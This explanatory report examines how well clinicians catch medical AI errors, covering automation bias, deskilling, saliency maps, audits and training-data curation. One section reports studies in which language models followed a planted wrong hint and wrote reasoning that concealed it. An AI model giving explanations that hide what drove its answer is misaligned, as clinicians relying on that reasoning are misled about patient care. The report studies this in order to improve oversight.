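A trial in lung pathology seems to give a much more reassuring result. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists each diagnose 658 cases twice, once with an AI model's prediction and once without, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy rose from 83.2% without the model to 91.7% with it. Pathologists who had been right unaided adopted a wrong output from the model in only 12 of the 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%).

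The 0.2% figure is low mainly because the model gave a wrong output in only 120 of the 5,264 readings. The other 5,144 readings provide no evidence of whether the pathologists would have resisted a wrong output. Adopting the model's error caused harm in 12 of the 120 readings where it was wrong, or 10%. If a less accurate model erred on 15% of cases and the pathologists responded in the same way, adopting its errors would cause harm in 1.5% of readings.

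When the model's output was wrong, the pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of 120 readings (22%). In 93, their final diagnosis matched the model's wrong one. In 81 of those 93, they had also been wrong without the model, so its output did not make the result worse, but their review did not catch the error either.

Pathologists who could make the right diagnosis unaided were misled fairly often. They were right unaided in at most 39 of the 120 readings: the 12 in which they abandoned a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one, the 26 in which their final diagnosis was correct, and one that ended in some other error. The wrong output therefore misled them in at least 12 of 39 of these readings, or about 31%.

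These estimates are uncertain because the 120 readings come from only 15 cases, each read by all eight pathologists, so a few unusual slides could have had a large effect. The pathologists also made the opposite mistake, ending up with a wrong diagnosis in roughly 340 readings where the model's output was right, a false override rate of about 7%.

Evidence from routine care is scarcer. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, cite a real-world deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation. Clinicians or other checks kept out the other 48. The documented recommendations were not necessarily carried out.

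The results are easier to compare when each uses the number of errors as its base.

| Errors shown to clinicians | Corrected or kept out |
|---|---:|
| Hallucinations in GPT-4o text, junior clinicians | 16% |
| Wrong lung diagnoses, pathologists | 22% (26 of 120) |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations in discharge documents | 27% (6 of 22) |
| Harmful recommendations in a live deployment | 42% (48 of 115) |
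| Wrong heart-sound classifications, last block | 58% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Unsupported statements in discharge documents | 82% (18 of 22) |

A hospital cannot assume that its own clinicians would detect errors at any one of these rates. But if their detection rate is low, review reduces errors only when they rarely overturn correct outputs. If a model errs on 5% of cases and clinicians catch 16% of its errors, the formula for error after review implies that they must overturn fewer than about 0.8% of its correct outputs for review to lower the overall error rate.

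### Ways to reduce overreliance

Training is the most obvious remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. Every physician in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had received 20 hours of training, and planted errors still lowered their scores. Physicians without the training might have done even worse, but the trial had no untrained group. It therefore cannot support Ashoo's conclusion that the training made no difference to automation bias.

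Several writers have also recommended that clinicians form their own view before they see the model's. The heart-sound experiment tested this by randomising participants to see the classifier's output before or after giving their own answer. Answering first did not help overall. In the last block, those who answered first ended up with 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the output at the start, though with 24 people in each group, this gap may be partly due to chance.

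Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants doubted themselves more than they doubted the classifier. Their confidence in their first answers fell during the experiment, and fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers stayed about as accurate. A participant who keeps disagreeing with a classifier that is supposedly 96% accurate may well conclude that their own judgment is wrong. On this account, an independent opinion helps only if the clinician has some reason to stand by it.

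Warnings about particular cases have done better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

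The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true gain could be quite small. If the whole 7.6-point gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain in those cases would be about 15 points.

The traffic light depends on the other models detecting the mistake. Language models learn from much of the same text, so all three could be wrong about the same claim, and a green light would appear beside it. Physicians might then trust the wrong recommendation more than they would without a light. A hospital would need to know how often this happens before relying on the light.

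*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of telling 272 people how well an AI performed. People made better decisions when they were told how the AI had performed on earlier cases like the current one, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. Telling them its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions.

Clinicians can use results from similar patients, but not overall accuracy, to decide which outputs to doubt, as in the earlier example of patients who had had surgery. The benchmark accuracy in the nudge trial was also a single overall number, so the light for each case may have produced most of the effect, although the trial did not test the two separately.

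Participants in the study by Gurney, Wang and colleagues made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI any better. This is encouraging for defenders of opaque models because a clinician may be able to judge when to doubt a model without following its reasoning. Whether explanations of the output also help is a separate question. The method is weakest for unusual patients, because few earlier cases resemble theirs. If a model was right on all ten earlier cases like the current one, its true error rate for such patients could still be as high as about 26%.

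Software can also withhold an output that is likely to be wrong. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* tests this on two models that estimate the fraction of blood the heart's main pumping chamber ejects with each beat. On poor or unusual ultrasound images, the models tended to give values in the normal range whatever the patient's true condition, so they could miss a failing heart. A second program flagged images likely to produce unreliable estimates, and accuracy improved when the models gave no estimate for them. Withholding an estimate prevents clinicians from relying on it if it is wrong, but someone must then measure the heart by hand, and these hearts are among the hardest to measure.

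Of these remedies, only benchmark accuracy combined with traffic lights has improved physicians' performance in a randomised trial described in this report. The physicians in that trial were working on written cases.

### Correcting an error well

Noticing an error does not guarantee a good correction. In the heart-sound experiment, rejecting a wrong answer always gave the right one, because the only options were "normal" and "abnormal". A doctor who rejects a treatment plan has many alternatives, some worse. In such cases, a detection rate that counts every rejection of a wrong output as a success would overstate the benefit of review.

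Clinicians can also remove correct information when they edit AI drafts. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, summarises a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians produced discharge notes for 50 cases, both manually and by editing AI drafts. The edited notes scored higher than the manually written ones, but slightly lower for completeness than the unedited drafts, at 4.23 against 4.34 on a five-point scale. The physicians may have cut details they considered unnecessary, so the lower score does not necessarily mean the notes were less safe.

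The problem becomes harder when an AI system continues to make decisions after a clinician has stepped in. Chen and colleagues replayed hospital and benchmark cases to several AI systems in stages, giving them only the information available at each point. After a system made its first error that called for action, the researchers continued the case. In one version they told the system only to reject its decision and reconsider, and in another they stated what was wrong, what to do instead and why.

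Across 150 errors that physicians had rated, the bare rejection resolved 24.8% and the full correction resolved 73.6%. A clinician who only clicks "reject" would often get another bad decision. But new problems were more common after the full correction. Within the next two decision points, 30.2% of the corrected cases contained a new potentially unsafe decision, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection.

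Chen and colleagues tested how AI systems respond to corrections, not how well clinicians write them. The researchers supplied the right answer, which a busy doctor may not know. The results still suggest that a clinician who corrects such a system should check its next few decisions. This makes review take longer, and writing a full correction already takes far longer than clicking a button.

### Loss of skill

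These experiments tested clinicians over a few hours or weeks. Working with a model for longer may weaken the skills a reviewer needs, as Bainbridge feared for industrial operators. The best-known clinical evidence comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous.

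The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, and compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients in the later period might have had fewer adenomas, for example, or doctors might have had less time for each procedure. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients but could not rule out all such causes.

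The result also does not show whether the doctors had lost skill or had become used to the software highlighting polyps and so searched less carefully when it was off. A lapse of attention might disappear after a reminder to slow down or a few weeks without AI, whereas a lost skill would require retraining. Researchers could tell the two apart by testing the same doctors again after a break from the software. They could also randomise doctors to several months of work with or without AI and then test everyone without it.

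Either explanation would weaken the case for clinician review. When the software is working, a doctor who searches less carefully will miss more of the polyps that it fails to mark. Hospitals could easily overlook this loss in their ordinary figures, because the software would still find most polyps and the overall detection rate might even rise. A hospital could check for this by having doctors work without AI on a few randomly chosen days and recording how many adenomas they find.

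The risk may be different for trainees, who might never develop the skill. In the lung pathology trial, AI assistance raised the accuracy of junior pathologists by 12.5 percentage points and of senior pathologists by 4.4. Juniors therefore have more to gain from using the model every day, but they also have more to learn, and the trial was too short to show whether they would learn less with it.

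Regular practice is the natural precaution against clinicians losing their diagnostic skills. Schlicker and colleagues note that asking clinicians for their own assessment first may help preserve these skills, even though it did not help them catch the classifier's errors. It would take longer for each patient, and nobody in the experiment used the classifier long enough to test whether it preserves skills.

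## Do explanations help clinicians judge the model's output?

Clinicians often miss a model's errors when they see only its output. An explanation could help if it showed them which outputs to doubt. In experiments, though, explanations have raised people's trust and confidence more reliably than their ability to spot errors. Developers and auditors can also use explanations, along with more direct tests, to look for faults before a model reaches patients.

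### How a saliency map is made

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of imaging models. Grad-CAM was the most common method, used in 20 of the studies. It produces a saliency map, shown as a heat map over the image.

Grad-CAM works on the last image-processing layer of a neural network. This layer holds a set of small grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. The method first calculates how much the score for a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, would change if the values in a grid rose slightly. The average change gives grid *k* a weight, *w*ₖ. If *A*ₖ is the grid's value at a given location, then

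heat at that location = max(0, sum of *w*ₖ*A*ₖ over all grids)

Suppose there are two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their values are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.8, which the map shows as heat. Where their values are 1 and 5, the sum is −0.5, and the map shows nothing because the sum is negative. Software then stretches the map over the original image and adds colour.

The second location counted against pneumonia, but on the map it looks the same as an area that had no influence. The map also shows where the influential patterns were but not what they were, which is the interpretability gap again. It is also coarse. In many networks the last grids are only 7 by 7, so one cell covers a large patch of a chest X-ray.

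A simpler method, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time and runs the model again. If covering a patch lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia from 80% to 50%, that patch gets a high score. This is easier to understand, but it still shows only which parts of the image affect the prediction, not why they affect it.

A heat map in the right place is also weak evidence that the output is correct. In *The Application of Design Thinking in Developing a Deep Learning Algorithm*, the heat maps from several hip-fracture detectors all highlighted the fractured hip. But when the developers tried the system in an emergency department, it raised a false alarm on 16% of the X-rays without a fracture (a specificity of 84%). A hip-fracture detector may well respond to the hip whether or not the bone is broken.

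### Why a language model's stated reasons may not match its answer

A language model's stated reasons may resemble those a doctor would write to support a diagnosis, regardless of what led the model to that diagnosis. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can influence the answer but do not have to. Researchers test whether they do by changing the question or the reasoning and running the model again.

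In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. In one test, they added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. In most of these explanations, a clinician would have found a medical argument for the wrong answer and no sign of the hint behind it. A wrong provisional diagnosis in a referral letter might have a similar effect, although the cue would be subtler.

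In another test, Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the phrase in the question that a reasoning step had relied on. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they take as a sign that the answer did not depend on many of the steps. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the hints, because most cases contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a doctor who lost one of them would often give the same answer too.

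In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited clinical details in exam questions and checked whether the models' reasoning reflected the changes. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", for example, one model still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 26% to 96%.

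Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. But the written reasoning often described a different patient or disease from the one in the question. Most of these models were small by current standards, so the strongest models may make this error less often.

Measuring accuracy does not reveal this problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct answers often came with less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones. Checking that an explanation is medically correct and complete is not enough either. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that such an explanation may have played no part in producing the answer.

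### Biased models and image explanations

An explanation that does not fully match the model's workings could still help a clinician catch errors. The best-known test of this is a randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

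The clinicians assessed two of the cases without AI, to measure their baseline accuracy, and six with a model's predictions. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 saw only the predictions. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from systematically biased ones. A biased model makes the same kind of mistake for a whole group of patients, for instance by overestimating the risk of pneumonia in everyone over 80. In principle, a heat map could expose such a fault by highlighting something irrelevant to the diagnosis.

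Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline with the standard model and its explanations but fell 11.3 points with the biased models, and explanations did not significantly reduce that drop. To benefit from the explanations, a clinician would have had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant, conclude that the prediction was unreliable and then make the right diagnosis without it.

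The 4.4-point gain is the difference between using a model with explanations and using no AI, so most of it may have come from the predictions. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 35 neurosurgeons that measured the two effects separately. The surgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. In another study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps while treating real patients, and did not change their diagnoses.

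There is much better evidence that explanations increase clinicians' trust than that they make clinicians' decisions safer. In the review, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust found that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found that they helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two that found harm, clinicians accepted the model's output in 86% of the cases where it had deliberately been made wrong. Most of the studies in the review were small, and about 60% had a high risk of bias.

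### Different effects on physicians and lay people

The largest recent experiment compared four ways of presenting a model's skin diagnosis: with a confidence level alone, with a heat map, with similar images that had the same diagnosis, or with a written explanation from a language model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a preprint of a paper that appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026. The language model, GPT-4V, explained the output of a separate image classifier, so its text could not be a record of how the classifier had reached the diagnosis.

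In the first part, 623 lay people each judged 12 moles as melanoma or harmless. The model classified ten of the moles correctly and two incorrectly.

| Change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction alone | With written explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| When the model was right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| When the model was wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| Over all 12 images | +4.8 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people follow the model more closely, whether it was right or wrong. They looked best overall because the model was usually right, although the overall differences between formats were not statistically significant. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, written explanations would still give better results than the bare prediction as long as the model was right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who compared only average accuracy would then choose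 the format that does the most harm when the model is wrong.

In one wrong explanation, a harmless but irregular mole was said to be melanoma because its halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, so this would seem plausible to someone who could not judge how much asymmetry matters. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

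In the second part, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin diseases from photographs and typed their answers. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by about 26 percentage points and the written explanation by about 18, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as evidence that clinical expertise protects against bad explanations.

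Accuracy on such hard cases is a poor measure of whether the physicians resisted bad advice, though they may well have done so. Their accuracy could fall by 11.5 points at most, whereas lay people's started at about 70% and could fall much further. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the model's wrong diagnosis would not change the accuracy figure.

The measure of deference has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they were never right on a case that the model got wrong. A physician who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of getting all two or three such cases wrong and being counted as deferential. The medical students who took the same test were counted as deferential more often than the physicians, but this may partly reflect weaker diagnostic skill.

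The researchers randomly assigned whether participants saw the model's answer before or after giving their own, which makes this comparison fairer. Participants generally deferred more often when they saw the AI's answer first. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, with written explanations, but the 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of format and order, so this is a difference of only about four people. The order did not affect final accuracy over all cases, but when the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its answer first. Answering first had no such benefit in the heart-sound experiment, so the best order remains uncertain.

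Written explanations did have one advantage for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08), even when the model was wrong. A physician who knows which of their own diagnoses are doubtful can order another test or ask a specialist.

### Misleading explanations and medical students

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested AI explanations on 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital training. The students answered 25 exam questions with no explanation, with correct explanations or with misleading ones. The misleading explanations often combined accurate premises with a false conclusion. Solan (2026) reports the results in *Study*.

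| | No explanation | Correct | Misleading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that matched the option promoted by the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (scale of 1 to 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

The first two rows together imply that students chose the promoted wrong option on about 64% of questions when they read an explanation supporting it, compared with about 20% when they saw no explanation. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about the same amount. Students who read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they could no longer use low confidence as a sign of a mistake.

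The weak effect of the correct explanations is harder to understand. If students simply believed what they read, correct explanations should have moved them towards the right option as strongly as misleading ones moved them away from it. The correct explanations may have pointed less clearly to one answer. The questions were also very hard for these students, who without help scored about the same as if they had guessed among five options.

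Practising doctors would probably do better than the students, who worked without supervision in an artificial test, as Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) note in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. But Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite an experiment in which language-model explanations also made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

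### Explanations that helped

Seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning improved radiologists' diagnoses in an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomised 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The last group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw only a single diagnosis.

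Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned in steps and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. On cases where every format was equally right or wrong, radiologists scored 94% with the steps and 90% with the diagnosis alone, and the effect of the steps was no longer significant. That analysis left out many of the cases where AI advice could have made the most difference, so it does not rule out a benefit from the steps themselves.

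Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the steps helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. When radiologists saw the steps, they followed wrong advice about 30% of the time, much less often than with the list of five (63% to 80%) but no less often than with the diagnosis alone (25% to 31%). Compared with the diagnosis alone, the steps seem mainly to have made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice. This is useful because they wrongly override the model less often, but it does not help them catch more of its errors.

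In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, explanations based on examples or medical concepts look more promising than heat maps. Example-based explanations show similar past cases, and one such method raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Concept-based explanations refer to features that clinicians already use. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists trusted a melanoma classifier more, and were more confident in their diagnoses, when it named the relevant features and marked where they were. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), also reports a gain in accuracy. A dermatologist can check whether the named feature is present at the marked spot, which is harder to do with a heat map.

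The two studies that found a safety benefit were both designed to make clinicians think harder. One added friction to the decision, and the other presented opposing explanations. Showing the case against a diagnosis may counter the one-sidedness that made the written explanations in the dermatology study so persuasive.

An explanation needs more than simplicity to be useful. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* reports that physicians who were shown a version of an AI tool for setting ventilators that summarised the model as a few rules asked the developers to remove it. They feared that it would give users "false security" and teach less experienced staff rules that nobody had validated.

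### Inspection before release

A clinician has a few minutes to judge one explanation for one patient. An auditor can run the model on thousands of past cases, change the inputs and look for patterns, as Ghassemi recommends. An imperfect explanation is much less dangerous in an audit because the auditor can test it before anyone relies on it. Suppose that 200 of 500 heat maps from a skin-cancer model highlight a ruler beside the mole. The auditor can crop out the ruler and run the images again. If the predictions change, the model was relying on the ruler. If they don't, the auditor has lost a little time, but no patient has received the wrong treatment.

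An audit of a hip-fracture model shows how much a good accuracy figure can leave out. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* describes models trained on 17,587 X-rays. The fracture model had an AUC of 0.78, meaning it would score a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture above one without a fracture 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers added data about the patient and the hospital's handling of the case, the AUC rose to 0.91.

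The researchers then checked what else a model could learn from the same images. It could identify the scanner model perfectly (AUC 1.00) and often tell whether the doctor had marked the X-ray order as a priority (AUC 0.79). Both can predict fractures even though neither is a sign of a broken bone, for example if patients with suspected fractures tend to go to a particular scanner.

To find out how much the fracture model depended on such clues, the researchers built test sets in which the clues no longer predicted fractures.

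| Test set | AUC for fracture |
|---|---:|
| Random sample | 0.78 |
| Balanced for patient traits | 0.67 |
| Balanced for patient traits and hospital processes | 0.52 |

The first drop in performance does not entirely reflect a flaw in the model, since traits such as age do affect the risk of a fracture. But the last figure is no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), so the model could not distinguish patients with fractures from those without once the two groups were alike in these other respects. A doctor who already knew that a patient was old and that the order was urgent might have taken the model's output as independent confirmation, when it largely repeated the same information.

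A heat map for one patient would probably not have exposed this fault, because a scanner can leave traces across the whole image. The audit found it by comparing groups of patients, which did not require understanding the model's calculations. In this respect the case supports the defenders of opaque models, who want to use testing to catch faults that explanations miss.

Hospitals could audit language models in a similar way, using the tests that exposed unfaithful reasoning. For example, a hospital could insert a wrong provisional diagnosis into 100 old referral letters and count how often the model's advice changed to match it. This would work even on a proprietary product, because the hospital only needs to control the input and read the output.

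Such audits can only test for clues that the auditors think of and have data on. The hip-fracture researchers could balance their test set for scanner and priority because the hospital had recorded both. Without those records, the model's AUC of 0.78 might have looked like evidence that it could recognise a fracture.

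## Can data curation remove a model's hidden faults?

Auditors look for faults in a finished model, while data curators try to prevent them by changing its training data. Curation appeals to defenders of opaque models because curators can work on the data without understanding the model, but they need some idea of what could be wrong with the data.

### The steps of curation

Suppose a group of hospitals wants a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The people curating its data would take roughly six steps, each aimed at a different fault.

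| Step | What the curators do | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target | Decide whether the model should find every collapsed lung or only untreated ones | A target that differs from what clinicians need |
| Choose patients | Take patients with and without the condition from the same hospitals, scanners and age groups | Shortcuts and missing groups |
| Label | Have radiologists read the images and settle disagreements | Wrong or inconsistent labels |
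| Split the data | Remove copies, and keep all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set | Leaks, which let a model score well by recognising images or patients it has already seen |
| Document gaps | Record who is missing and how the labels arose | Later use of the data for unsuitable patients or purposes |
| Check subgroups | Measure accuracy separately for small collapses, each scanner, women and so on | Failures that a good average hides |

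Labelling is often the most expensive step, so developers look for ways to automate it. According to *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset*, the best-known public chest X-ray collections rely mainly on software that extracts labels from radiologists' reports. Ambiguous wording, hasty grammar and expressions of doubt can cause the software to assign the wrong label. Radiologists may also leave minor findings out of a report. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that in one collection of bone and joint X-rays, the label "abnormal" was applied to 92% of fractures but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease.

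Rechecking only the labels that a trained model disagrees with saves reviewers time, but it misses wrong labels that the model agrees with. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* reports such errors in the labels for a model that detects the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Three epidemiologists re-read all 44 images on which the model and the label disagreed, and agreed with the model on nine. They also re-read 20 images that the model and the label both classed as negative, and disagreed with that classification for five. The sample is small, but wrong labels were at least as common among these agreed negatives (25%) as among the disagreements (20%).

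### Accurate records of the wrong target

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. The algorithm that Mangalam and Kiyono cite, which used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, helps choose these patients. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues reported in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

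Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that the algorithm predicted future costs about as accurately for Black patients as for white patients. But Black patients were less likely to receive treatment, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients.

Suppose that treating each chronic illness costs $2,000 a year, and that one group of patients receives only 80% of the care it needs. A patient in that group with five illnesses costs $8,000, the same as a patient with four illnesses in the other group, so both get the same score although the first has 25% more illnesses. In the real data, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients at the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme.

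Cleaning the data would not have solved this problem, just as it would not have helped with the records that made pneumonia patients with asthma look low-risk. Testing how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the fault in the cost model. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with separate records of illness, which a developer with only billing data could not have done.

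The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The researchers had calculated that removing the bias entirely would raise the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

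### Shortcuts from the source of an image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained models to recognise the disease on chest X-rays, often taking images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models the same way to see what the models learned. The 408 positive images came from journal figures and websites, and the roughly 112,000 negative images came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two collections predicted the disease.

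The models did well on held-out images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Saliency maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. To test whether the letters affected the predictions, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping the markers changed the output more than swapping random patches of the same size.

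DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on better data, using positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, published by the same research team. These models also did well on held-out images and poorly on images from elsewhere. The negative images all came from one hospital, while the positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period, so the models could still have learned other shortcuts.

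Even external validation can miss some shortcuts. For example, a network can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both the training data and the new hospital's data, a model that partly relies on sex will look accurate in both places.

Researchers have since developed ways to screen a collection for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "detectives", models that each check for a particular image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.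 This is good evidence for involving clinicians in curation, but the curated collections could still contain shortcuts that the detectives were not built to find.

### Child patients, merged collections and leaks

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed the literature on COVID-19 models for chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies and examined in detail the 61 that were relevant and well enough documented. None of the 61 described a model fit for clinical use.

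Many of the problems came from the data. In 16 of the 61 studies, the comparison group came from a pneumonia collection in which every patient was between one and five years old. The patients with COVID-19 were adults, so a model could do well just by telling adults from children. Other studies used what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets", which are assembled from existing collections and released under a new name. One team tested its model on a collection that contained both of its training collections, though it thought the test data came from outside.

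Roberts and colleagues advised developers to trace where images came from and to match the groups they compare by age and other characteristics. They also suggested running finished models on X-rays taken before the pandemic. A model that often labels those images as COVID-19 must be responding to something other than the disease.

Later reviews have found similar problems in other diseases. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* covers 44 studies, of which only two met all three of its criteria for credible results. It describes an experiment in which a model appeared to be 94% accurate when slices of the same patient's brain scan could fall in both the training and test sets, but only 66% accurate when the researchers kept each patient's slices in the same set.

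A search for duplicate images can miss many of them. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, published in October 2026, audits a collection of brain tumour scans described as free of duplicates. A first search found that 757 of the 1,600 test images had an exact or near copy in the training set, or belonged to a group of copies that did. A second search, which also recognised mirrored and rotated copies, raised the number to 1,269, or 79%. The remaining test images all showed tumours, so researchers could not use them to measure how often a model reports a tumour where there is none.

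Overlap between training and test data does not always inflate a model's score. In *From benchmark to user*, a study of an oral health screening tool, 17% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. The model scored 0.771 on the full test set and 0.772 without those images. One reason may be that the duplicated images were harder, since the model scored only 0.660 on them. Developers therefore need to measure how duplicates affect the score as well as find them.

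Some leaks cannot be removed from public data. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* points out that software can find copied images by comparing them, but needs patient identifiers to find different images of the same person. One public oral cancer collection has 1,224 images from 230 patients but no identifiers, according to *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*. Anyone who splits it into training and test sets will almost certainly put some patients in both.

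### Hidden subgroups

A model can perform well on average while failing on a rare, dangerous form of a disease. If the labels do not separate that form from the others, nobody will see the failure in the results. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cancers, all with the same label, of which 50 are a fast-growing type.

| | Cancers | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
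|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow-growing | 950 | 931 | 19 | 98% |
| Fast-growing | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 49 | 95% |

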